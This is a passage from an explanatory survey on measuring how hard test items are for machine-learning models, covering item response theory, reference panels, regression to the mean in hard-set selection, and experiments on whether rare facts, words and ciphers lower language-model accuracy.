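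The fitted formula predicts that model i will fail question j with probability 1 − P_ij. A question is **disproportionately difficult** for a model if the model's actual error r_ij, measured over repeated runs, is well above this prediction:

excess error = r_ij − (1 − P_ij)

For example, a model with an ability of 1.5 might answer two questions that each have a discrimination of 1. The first has a difficulty of −0.5, so the model should fail it 12% of the time, but it fails 60% of the time. The second has a difficulty of 3.5, so the model should fail it 88% of the time, and it fails 90% of the time. The second question is harder if judged by error rate alone, but most models of this ability would fail it, and this model's error rate is only 2 points higher than expected. On the first question, its error rate is 48 points higher than expected, which reveals a weakness peculiar to this model.

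Question difficulty should be estimated without the model under test, because that model's failures would raise b_j and hide part of the excess. Hofmann and colleagues estimated their question parameters from the answers of 102 language models, which excluded the six they wanted to test and any close relatives of those six. The 102 models form a reference panel, a fixed set of other models whose errors determine which items count as hard.

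Such a panel needs to be large. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that how precisely a question's parameters can be estimated depends mainly on how many models have answered it, and that tests of language models often have few models and many questions. It also restricts "ability" to performance on one benchmark under one set of testing rules, so a model's ability on a mathematics test may poorly predict its errors on legal questions.

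Discrimination can also help find faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, good models lose marks for correct answers, so the chance of an answer being marked correct hardly rises with ability. Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination were mislabelled.

Under the two-parameter formula, the model with the higher ability has the better chance on every question, so a single ability score cannot explain why two equally good models fail different questions. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differ by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy is better at questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug is better at logical deduction.

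Luo and colleagues instead place every model and question on a two-dimensional map and subtract the distance between them, d_ij:

P_ij = σ(θ_i − b_j − d_ij)

If a question is unusually far from a model on the map, the model does worse on it than its ability and the question's difficulty would suggest. In the Navigation task, the map separated the 145 questions whose answer is "No" from the 105 whose answer is "Yes". This could be because models that lean towards one answer do better on the questions where it is correct, although the two groups might also differ in content.

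Multiple-choice letters have a similar effect. Two variants of Mistral 7B scored 109 and 113 out of 250 on a task about humorous changes to names, but one was about 30 percentage points better when the answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. Across four benchmarks, the map grouped questions by their correct answer more strongly when the program scored option letters than when it scored the text of the options. It is therefore worth shuffling the options and testing a model again before concluding that it is weak on a subject.

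### What difficulty scores pick up

If different scores produced much the same ranking, the choice between them would hardly matter. Carlini and colleagues tested this in 2019 on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and ImageNet (a large photograph collection). They used five scores, which they regarded as measures of how well a dataset represents an example. Two were ensemble agreement and the models' average confidence. The others were:

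- the smallest change to the image that makes the model change its answer
- how much the model's output changes after further training on data that leaves the image out
- how much privacy protection the training can have before the model stops classifying the image reliably.

Privacy protection here means limiting each example's influence during training and adding noise, so that the model can't rely on any one example. The model still learns common patterns, but it may not learn unusual ones.

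The five scores were strongly correlated on all four datasets. They also roughly matched human judgement in a study where 400 people picked the best or worst example of a class from nine images. When 50 of them saw the same sets of images, agreement was 80% on the worst image and 27% on the best.

The disagreements between scores were more informative. The ensembles were very confident about some Fashion-MNIST "shirts" that looked like dresses or shorts, but these images had poor privacy scores, and small changes to them altered the model's answer. Carlini and colleagues call these memorised exceptions, because a model can only become confident about them by learning them individually. Many are mislabelled or ambiguous.

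Carlini and colleagues found "uncommon submodes" by looking for images that scored badly only under privacy protection. In MNIST, these included every handwritten 1 with serifs in the training set. These 1s are rare but easy for an ordinary model, which handles them well, and hard for a model with strong privacy protection, which gets them wrong. The evidence for both categories is mostly visual, since the researchers chose the cut-offs themselves and then inspected the images that met them.

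Seedat and colleagues ran a more controlled test of 13 scoring methods. They began mainly with MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which fewer than 0.5% of labels are wrong, and planted hard examples of known types:

- mislabelled images, with labels changed at random or to a class that people might confuse with the right one
- outliers, such as noisy images or photographs of animals among handwritten digits
- atypical images, which they shifted partly out of the frame or enlarged.

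They then checked how well each score separated the planted images from the rest. They tested eight types of hardness, two network designs and different proportions of planted images, with repeated runs, for a total of more than 14,000 set-ups.

Random mislabelling and unrelated images were much easier to detect than plausible mislabelling and atypical images. Scores that track the model's confidence during training worked best overall. These scores, and one based on distance from the class average, gave the most consistent rankings from run to run. Most methods got worse as the proportion of planted images increased.

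A method that does well in this test can find a planted type of image among ordinary ones, but it may not be able to distinguish a mislabelled image from an atypical one. Seedat and colleagues warn that users cannot tell from the scores which type of hardness a dataset contains. This limits how an evaluator can use the scores, because mislabelled and atypical images call for different remedies.

The weak results for atypical images could likewise mean either that the scores missed hard images or that the networks had little trouble with some of the atypical images. Seedat and colleagues count any image they shifted or enlarged as hard, whether or not the model gets it wrong.

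### Whose difficulty counts?

Researchers who predict the movements of road users disagree about which model's errors should define a hard case. *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* used a Kalman filter's errors because labelling the cases by hand was impractical and the filter was a common, simple baseline. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FEND*, argue that an advanced neural network's errors better indicate which cases are hard for such networks.

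Both papers report results for the same trained network, Trajectron++ EWTA, on the pedestrian dataset ETH-UCY. The table gives the network's average error in metres at the end of the predicted path. The network makes several guesses, and the error is measured only for the closest one.

| Ranking used to choose the cases | Hardest 1% | Hardest 2% | Hardest 3% | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter's errors | 0.87 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.32 |
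| The network's own errors | 2.54 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 0.32 |

The filter's hardest 1% of inputs are easier for the network than its hardest 2% or 3%. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern up to the hardest 5%, so the top 1% are easier for the network than the next 4%. This is probably because the filter extrapolates one person's motion and ignores everyone else. If a pedestrian turns to avoid a group in the way, the filter predicts a straight path, but a network that takes the group into account can predict the turn.

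However, the filter still has some use, because the network's error on the filter's hardest 1% is almost three times its average error. On nuScenes, a driving dataset, the network's error does rise towards the top of the filter's ranking, from 0.88 metres for the hardest 3% to 1.02 metres for the hardest 1%.

The choice of which model's errors rank the inputs can reverse a conclusion about whether a training method works. Resampling is a common method that trains the network on hard cases more often. In *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*, resampling raised the network's error from 0.87 to 1.22 metres on the 1% of cases that were hardest for the filter. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the error from 2.54 to 2.17 metres on the 1% that were hardest for the network itself. The two teams trained their resampled networks separately, so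 the ranking may not be the only reason for the difference.

Park and colleagues use their predictor's current failures to measure difficulty. They reject the filter, as they do clustering, because it doesn't necessarily find the cases the predictor gets wrong. Their choice makes sense for their purpose, which is to generate more training data for those cases.

In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) still defend the filter as a "reasonably well-calibrated" approximation of difficulty. They sorted road users' situations into groups, averaged the filter's error over each group and built two test sets from the groups with the highest averages. One set combined situations from the predictor's training data in new ways, and the other contained situations absent from that data.

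By the Kalman filter's measure, both test sets were about 20% harder than the corresponding validation sets, which contained familiar situations. After Stoler and colleagues balanced the results by filter difficulty, the neural predictor's error still rose by 5.0% on the new combinations and 14.7% on the new situations. They attribute the gap to differences between the test sets in what the predictor has seen. A Kalman filter does not learn from the training scenes, so its errors cannot depend on which scenes are missing from training.

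If difficulty means the expected error of a stated model, the filter's errors measure difficulty for the filter and are only a rough guide to difficulty for a neural network. But the filter stays the same from one study to the next, so researchers can compare several predictors on the same cases. A reference panel of neural predictors would also allow this, and its errors would probably be a better guide to difficulty for neural networks.

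### Failures that disappear on a rerun

Measuring difficulty by a model's own failures can mistake chance failures for hard items. If a model fails every item 10% of the time at random, it will fail about 100 items in a test of 1,000, and an evaluator might put these into a hard set. On a rerun, the model will pass about 90 of them, so its score on the hard set will rise from 0% to 90%, even though the model has not improved and the 100 items were never harder than the rest. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

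Real tests contain a mixture of items with different failure rates. Suppose the model fails 900 of the items 5% of the time and the other 100 items 80% of the time. The first run will produce about 45 failures from the easy group and 80 from the hard group, so 125 items will be labeled hard. On a rerun, the model will fail about 2 of the 45 and 64 of the 80, which means it passes about 47% of the items labeled hard without having improved.

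One remedy is to choose the items with one set of runs and score the model on another. The 47% then becomes the baseline that a new version of the model has to beat. The evaluator can also keep only items that the model fails repeatedly. Requiring three failures in a row would exclude almost all of the 900 easy items, but it would keep only about 51 of the 100 hard ones.

Regression to the mean can also affect results for a model that always gives the same output for a given input, because its particular mistakes depend partly on chance events in training. Wang and colleagues chose their hardest cases by the original network's errors on the test data. All five alternative training methods they compared beat the original network on its worst 1%. Even resampling did, although it raised the error across all cases from 0.32 to 0.47 metres. Some of these gains are probably real, since the methods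 target hard cases, but some would probably appear if the researchers retrained the original network with a different random start.

It is fairer to compare FEND with the best earlier method designed for this problem, because neither was used to select the cases. FEND's error on the worst 1% was 2.13 metres, compared with 2.33 for the earlier method. Its error was also lower on the Kalman filter's hardest 5%, at 0.76 metres against 0.90, so its advantage doesn't depend on how Wang and colleagues selected the cases.

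Park and colleagues report two measures of error. The first is the error on the 1% of cases that an earlier predictor found hardest. The second is the error that the new predictor exceeds in only 0.1% of cases, whichever cases those are. On a large driving dataset, retraining just the final part of the network on balanced data reduced the first measure by 7% but left the second unchanged, so the retrained network's own worst errors were as large as before. The method that Park and colleagues propose reduced both measures by more than a quarter.

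### Tests built from earlier models' failures

Many benchmark designers keep questions that current models fail, to make the test hard enough to be useful. This puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their failures are unrelated. If a designer keeps only the 300 questions that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second about 70%. Rerunning the test will correct this if the failures were random, but not if the first model fails those questions every time, because the designer has then selected for that model's particular weaknesses.

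Filtered tests also get easier as models improve. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, was built from questions that the models of the day failed. The exam's paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

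Better models are the main explanation for this rise, although the tools may also have helped. Regression to the mean can't explain much of it, because any questions that the earlier models had failed by bad luck would already have raised their scores in 2025. If all the questions had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the change from 8% to 74.2% would be a gain of 3.5 units of ability. On that scale, the questions' difficulty b_j stays the same, but the best model's expected error falls from 92% to about 26%.

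The most useful questions for comparing models also change with the models' ability. In the two-parameter formula, a question gives the most information about a model that has a 50% chance of passing it. With a discrimination of 1, it gives about one-fourteenth as much information about a model whose ability is four units higher. In Hofmann and colleagues' simulation for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the most informative questions went from very easy to very hard as a model's ability increased during training.

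An evaluator can keep a set of hard questions unchanged so that later scores remain comparable, but the questions are hard only relative to the models that failed them.

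## Does rarity alone make an input harder for a language model?

Language models answer questions about obscure facts much less accurately than questions about well-known ones. Rarity may not be the cause, because obscure facts also differ in other ways. A better test keeps the task the same and varies only rarity. Researchers have tried this with training documents, ciphers, grammar and maths problems. The effect ranges from almost nothing to the loss of about three-quarters of a model's correct answers.

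### Facts that few documents mention

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in two large question sets. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a language model from 2022, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

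*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia pageviews. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but its davinci-003 version answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every type of question, such as who directed a film. It didn't for questions about which country something belongs to, where the models did well on both famous and obscure entities. The models could often guess the country from the name, since a village's name can look Finnish even if the village never appeared in the training data.

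Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, found a similar pattern in nanochat, a family of small models with public training data. For each question, they searched the training data for the 100 best-matching documents and kept those that contained the answer. A language model then removed documents that contained the answer only by coincidence. When nanochat had no documents to consult, it was more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 supporting documents in its training data as on questions with one to five.

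The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, didn't follow this pattern. Gu and colleagues suggest that they lack the capacity to memorise facts. But these models got fewer than 3% of questions right even when the prompt included a training passage containing the answer. They were probably too weak to answer questions at all, in which case we can't infer much about memory from their results.

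### What else differs between rare and common facts

A fact that few documents mention may also be harder for reasons other than rarity. Several villages may share a name while the answer key lists only one of them, and a question about a minor official may be harder to guess than one about a president. Such hidden differences are called confounders. Godbole and Jia's unlikely test questions had one too, since more of them needed complicated database queries. Some inputs are also hard even though they are common.

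Exact-match counts also miss paraphrases, as Su, Wu and colleagues note in *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026). But random errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so they probably did not create the pattern.

In the nanochat results, frequency had a weaker effect when Gu and colleagues put a passage with the answer in the prompt, but the models still did better on frequent answers. This may be a sign of confounding. A model that can read the answer shouldn't need to have memorised it, so the questions with frequent answers may have been easier for other reasons. Gu and colleagues prefer the explanation that a model's stored knowledge helps it use the passage, though both explanations could be true.

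In one of two checks for confounding, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered the same kind of question. People did best on questions with few relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. Their success makes it unlikely that the rare questions were badly worded or confusing. But these people could read the background text, so the result can't show whether the facts were equally easy to remember.

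In the other check, Kandpal and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the training data. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text. They then picked 100 questions from each range of relevant document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model was clearly less accurate than the old one on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that originally had few, both models did badly and the difference between them was small.

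This is good evidence that the documents themselves matter, because both models answered the same questions. But the deletions removed about 30% of the training data, which made the new model slightly worse in general. They also took each fact from common to absent, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy a model loses when the number of documents falls from 1,000 to 10.

### Ciphers with unlikely answers

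Changing the training data is expensive, so most researchers change the input instead. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used tasks with fixed rules, such as shift ciphers. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a set number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. To decode a message with a shift of 13, you move each letter back 13 places. The steps are the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words.

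GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this because a model trained to predict the next word of internet text should favour likely text, even in a task where likelihood is irrelevant. GPT-4's mistakes could be very fluent, as when it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" for a message that read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

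McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, of the input and of the task itself. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in four of their comparisons.

| What they varied | Task | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Decode a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Reverse a sequence of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encode a sentence with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
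| The task | Translate into a common or rare form of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

A rare task can be almost identical to a common one. The rule "multiply by 9/5 and add 32" is common on the web because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and GPT-4 applied it correctly to 328. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, GPT-4 gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. Similarly, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times more common in internet text than one that shifts by 12, though neither is harder to carry out.

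In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of this work with an early version of OpenAI's o1, which writes out hidden reasoning before it answers. The model was much better than GPT-4 at ciphers, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% on the most likely answers to 47% on the least likely.

The rarity of the task seemed to matter much less. On five tasks that each had a common and a rare version, o1 scored about the same on both. But many of these scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference to appear, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the answer was very likely, but did worse with 12, the rarer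 shift, when the answer was less likely.

When o1 formed acronyms, it scored 100% using the first letters of words and 99.9% using the second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens for the rarer cipher, but about the same number for both versions of the other three tasks.

### Have newer models outgrown this?

GPT-4 and this version of o1 are old by the standards of 2026, but later work addresses some of the same questions. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o on ciphers made from real English words and from random nonsense words. It decoded 100% of the real-word texts at a shift of 3, 80% at a shift of 6 and 68% at a shift of 9. For nonsense words, the figures were 28%, 40% and 32%.

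A shift of 3 is the classic Caesar cipher and the most common of the three shifts on the web, but it helped GPT-4o only when the words were also familiar. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised how some ordinary words look in this cipher. Each figure comes from only 25 texts, so the gap between 28% and 40% is three texts, but the gap between real words and nonsense is much too large to be chance. Nonsense words may also be harder to process because they split into unusual tokens, which would confound the comparison with real words.

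*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested o3-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, on all 25 possible shifts. With a simple prompt, the model decoded between 94% and 98% of the words, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. At its best, it made 10 errors in 625 words. Even if all 10 had involved shifts other than the familiar 1, 3 and 13, the model would still have decoded 98% of the words with unfamiliar shifts.

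So o3-mini has little trouble with unfamiliar shifts. But Chen and colleagues only used words from the most probable group, so their results can't show whether unlikely answers still cause trouble. No one appears to have published a repeat of the full set of tasks on a model from 2026. Current models would probably decode short messages almost perfectly, so a useful repeat would need harder items, like the lists of words beginning with "i".

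### The same grammar with rarer words

A larger and more recent experiment found that rare words have surprisingly little effect on how well models judge grammar. It builds on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired, nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

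BLiMP covers 67 grammatical contrasts, mostly with common words. For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) generated 1,000 new sentence pairs for every contrast at each of three levels of word frequency. The typical noun, verb or adjective appears about 11 times per million words of English at the common level, 0.7 at the rare level and 0.07 at the very rare level. They tested seven base models, which are trained only to predict text, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families.

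The log probability per word of the correct sentences was on average 2.58 lower with the rarest words than with the most common ones. If these are natural logarithms, each word was about 13 times less likely, and an eight-word sentence was nearly a billion times less likely. Yet accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, from 76% to 79% with the most common words.

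The two results are compatible because a model's score depends on the difference between two probabilities:

margin = log p(correct sentence) − log p(incorrect sentence)

If rare words lower both terms by 20, the margin doesn't change. In practice, the average margin fell from 2.70 with common words to 2.62 with very rare ones. An evaluator who used log probability to measure difficulty would have concluded that the sentences with rare words were much harder for the models, even though the models' grammatical choices were nearly as good as with common words.

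The average loss is small, but the losses on some contrasts are large. White and Arase also asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities the models gave to "Yes". The table shows results from this method, averaged over six of the models. White and Arase left out the smallest Gemma model because its performance was close to guessing.

| Contrast | What the model must know | Accuracy with common words | Change with very rare words |
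|---|---|---|---|
| "Himself" or "herself" in a subordinate clause | The gender of a noun: a bhikkhuni, or Buddhist nun, is a woman | 90.5% | −17.9 points |
| Passives | Whether a verb can take an object | 91.4% | −15.1 points |
| Missing objects | Whether a verb can do without its object | 87.0% | −14.4 points |
| Causatives | Whether a verb can mean making something happen | 93.1% | −9.2 points |
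| Agreement across a relative clause | Whether the subject is singular or plural | 82.3% | +5.0 points |

The biggest losses are on contrasts that require knowing a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because you can readjust something but you can't flounce something. Readers can't infer this about "flounce" from a general rule, but they can usually tell from an unfamiliar noun's ending whether it is plural.

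Rare words even helped with some kinds of agreement. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the verb must agree with "lieutenant", but the familiar sequence "sergeants have" can lead a model to choose "have". White and Arase suggest that rare words remove this source of error, because a sequence like "zombis have" hardly ever appears in the training data.

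The scoring method affects how large the overall loss appears. For missing objects, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.6% when the researchers asked the models directly, but only from 66.6% to 65.0% when they compared sentence probabilities. Accuracy under the second method started about 20 points lower, so it had less room to fall. Across all 67 contrasts, the loss was between 1.2 and 4.5 points for the models that could use the question format properly, including three tuned to follow instructions. The range of 0.6 to 2.6 points may therefore be an underestimate.

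White and Arase argued against two other explanations for the overall loss. Rare words split into more tokens, which raised the average sentence length from 9.7 tokens to 14.0. But when they compared sentences with similar numbers of tokens, the loss grew from 1.5 points to 2.4. Rare words also produce strange combinations. At the very rare level, 86% of linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never appeared in a large corpus of American English, compared with 18% at the common level. That such a large increase came with a loss of only 1.5 points suggests that odd combinations matter only a little.

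Faulty test items are a more serious concern. Three native English speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On contrasts where the models' performance had declined, when the speakers made a choice, they picked the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. The proportion of pairs they couldn't decide on rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, and for very rare words the most common reason was that they didn't know a word. On contrasts where the models' performance had held steady, the speakers scored about 98% whether the words were common or rare.

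The researchers then kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three people had chosen the intended sentence. This reduced the models' decline on the affected contrasts from 6.7 points to 4.2, so unclear items may explain over a third of the decline. But the filter also removes valid items that contain a word the judges didn't know. Unfamiliar words are what make these items difficult, so the filter may have removed part of the real effect too.

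### Words a model has seen once

White and Arase took their word frequencies from general English, not from the models' own training data. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) counted words in the exact text their models had learned from. They tested 16 small models, with one version of each of eight designs trained on 10 million words and another on 100 million. These amounts were meant to be closer to what people hear and read.

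The test swaps words between sentences. It turns "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" into "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". The model should give the originals a higher probability. Other versions of the test swap different forms of a word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", or break the agreement between a noun and another word. The tested words appear in the training data anywhere from once to more than 512 times. The tests of word form and agreement also include forms that never appear there.

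Algayres and colleagues checked that the questions about meaning were answerable. They replaced the rare word with the invented word "blick", gave a much larger language model one training sentence containing it, and asked which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept an item only if the larger model passed all four versions of this check. A model that could learn enough from a single sentence should therefore be able to answer the remaining questions.

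Accuracy still dropped steeply. Models trained on 100 million words scored 29 points lower on the rarest words than on the most common ones in tests of meaning, 18 points lower in tests of word forms and 8 points lower in tests of agreement. For models trained on 10 million words, the drops were 32, 20 and 13 points. Accuracy on agreement fell least, as in White and Arase's results.

Even so, the models did better than chance on words they had seen only once. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a model may work out part of a word's meaning from its pieces, or may learn something from one exposure during training, but they couldn't tell which.

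The models also differed more from one another on rare words. In the test of meaning, the gap between the best and worst models trained on 100 million words was 3.8 times as wide on the rarest words as on the most common ones. Models that perform similarly on common words can therefore differ widely on rare ones. Among models trained on 10 million words, however, the gap on agreement was slightly narrower for rare words.

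Another result suggests that missing knowledge of the word is part of the problem. When the researchers put a training sentence containing the rare word before the unchanged test sentence, accuracy on meaning rose by about 5 points on average for words seen fewer than eight times. Adding a sentence this way made the models worse on more common words and on the other two tests.

### Stored items and general rules

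These results suggest that rarity hurts a model's performance much less when a general rule gives the answer than when the model has to store the answer separately. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction by Kalai and Vempala. Arbitrary facts, such as the year *The Shining* came out, can only be learned from text that states them. Systematic facts follow from rules, so a model that understands decimals can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the two numbers together.

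For arbitrary facts, Kalai and Vempala prove a lower limit on how often a model will make false statements when it generates text freely. Leaving out small terms, it is:

rate of false statements ≥ n₁/N − calibration error

Here N is the number of training documents and n₁ is the number of facts that appear exactly once. Calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. If 20% of documents state a fact found nowhere else, a well-calibrated model will make false statements at least about 20% of the time. The proof assumes that each document states one fact and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A general rule violates the second assumption because it makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others.

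Most of the evidence fits this distinction. A film's director and whether "flounce" takes an object are both arbitrary facts, and models do worse on such facts when they are rare. Agreement follows a rule, and models still handle it well when the words are rare. Questions about countries fall in between, since the form of a name is often a good clue.

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, add evidence from compression, which stores a model's internal numbers less precisely so it can run on cheaper hardware. They asked 27 models to define 429 rare words and use each in sentences, before and after compression. Under the strongest compression, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions, but usually a far smaller share of their sentences. One small model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song before compression.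 Afterwards it didn't recognise the word, but still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

To check whether rarity was responsible, Singh and colleagues also tested 100 common words. All eight small models they compared lost more definitions of rare words than of common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six. This suggests that separately stored knowledge of rare words is fragile. But the prompt for the sentence task supplied the word, so a model could pass by copying it, and most models with more than about 3 billion parameters kept nearly all their definitions. Singh and colleagues also cite a contrary 2026 result by Wu and others, who found that compressing models with 8 or 9 billion parameters damaged answers about popular entities more than answers about rare ones.

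The cipher results don't fit well with the distinction between rare and hard inputs. The same rule decodes every message, but GPT-4 did better on likely sentences than on unlikely ones. Rare wording also lowers scores on maths problems, even when the arithmetic is the same. *Adam's Law* reworded school maths problems in more common or less common words, and kept 738 for which three annotators agreed that the meaning hadn't changed. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in common words and 63.6% in rarer ones. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B also scored about 8 percentage points lower on the rarer wording.

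This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. The rewording instructions specified "less common, more complex words" for one version and "more common, simpler words" for the other, so complexity changed along with rarity. The simpler versions may also have been closer to the original problems, which are on the web. Neither objection applies to the ciphers.

A second mechanism would explain the ciphers. A model may know the rule but apply it unreliably, and fall back on whichever answer is more common. The odds that it chooses the right answer over a particular wrong one would then be roughly:

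odds of the right answer = odds from the working × (frequency of the right answer ÷ frequency of the wrong one)

Suppose a model's letter-by-letter working favours the right word by 4 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common. The odds become 4 to 100, and the model picks the right word about 4% of the time. If its working favoured the right word by 10,000 to 1, the odds would be 100 to 1 and the model would be right 99% of the time.

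On this account, rarity should matter less as a model gets better at a task and matter again when the task gets harder. McCoy and colleagues found this pattern in o1, which handled common and rare tasks equally well until they made the tasks harder. They offer a similar explanation and add that o1 may also favour reasoning that leads to a likely answer because that answer seems more plausible.

A preference for common words would also explain why rare words did so little harm in White and Arase's experiment. Both sentences in a pair contain nearly the same rare words, so the preference affects them about equally and mostly cancels out. A model decoding a cipher, by contrast, can write any word, including a common one that is wrong. Good scores on rare words in a two-choice test therefore don't guarantee that a model will get rare words right in its own writing.

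The two mechanisms need different remedies. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting a model run a program, which would decode an unlikely message as reliably as a likely one. But a program that only does calculations would not help a model name the director of a film it has never read about.

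## Why are some common inputs hard?

A model can see thousands of examples of a pattern in training and still make mistakes on it. The input may be ambiguous, or the answer key may be wrong. The task may need many steps, or the input may reach the model in a form that hides information it needs. All of these lower a test score in the same way, so an evaluator has to change the test to find out which one is responsible.

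### Telling the causes apart

Checking the answer key first makes sense because every other check relies on it. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%. An evaluator can ask experts to answer the failed items without seeing the key or the model's output. If the experts agree with one another and with the model, the key is probably wrong.

If experts disagree on the answer, the input may not contain enough information to settle it. Someone who asks "Is it raining in Portland?" could mean Oregon or Maine. A model that always answers for Oregon will sometimes be wrong, and that error is irreducible. If the mistakes disappear once the question names the state, the missing detail caused them.

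A common task can be hard because it has many steps and the model can make a mistake at any of them, even if each step is as simple as adding two digits. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it will complete 10 steps correctly about 90% of the time and 50 steps about 61% of the time. One way to test whether length is the problem is to split the task into smaller questions and see whether accuracy rises.

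Splitting a question can also do harm. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model trained to generate sub-questions about an image. On 500 questions about photographs, it correctly answered 69 that the original model had got wrong, but failed 42 that the original had got right. Results for counting improved by 50%, while those for recognising colours fell by 37.5%. A colour question needs only one step, so the extra steps added opportunities for error. In many failures, a sub-answer contained the right concept, but the wording of the final answer didn't match the key. An evaluator who uses this test should therefore compare results by question type, since an overall average would mix the gains with the losses.

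Sometimes a common input is hard because of its format. A language model receives "strawberry" as a few tokens, or chunks of text, instead of ten letters, so counting the r's requires information about how each token is spelled. Putting spaces between the letters usually gives each one its own token. If accuracy then rises, the original format was at least part of the problem.

Images can hide information in a similar way. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a blog post, reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the label, but did much worse when it stopped short. A clock's hour hand usually ends well inside the ring of numerals. Redrawing the clock with a longer hour hand doesn't change the time or the number of steps needed to read it, so it would be a good test of whether the hand's length causes the errors.

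A model can also follow a familiar association and overlook a fact in the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested this with 500 questions about everyday choices, each with two options. For example, a question might ask whether to walk or drive to a garage 200 metres away so that a mechanic can check the car's identification number. The short distance suggests walking, but the mechanic needs the car. Gemini failed 3.6% of the questions, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek-chat 36.4%. Guessing would fail 50%. On 42% of the questions, at least one of the four models failed, so the problem was not limited to a few badly written questions. To test whether the association causes a failure, an evaluator could change the distance to 20 kilometres, which removes the misleading cue without changing the right answer.

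### Does any everyday request still defeat the best models?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, tests models on questions that most people find easy. It gave 18 models 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a task. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they passed only 80.5% to 92.4% of the families when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and related versions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). It still failed about 10 of the 136 families.

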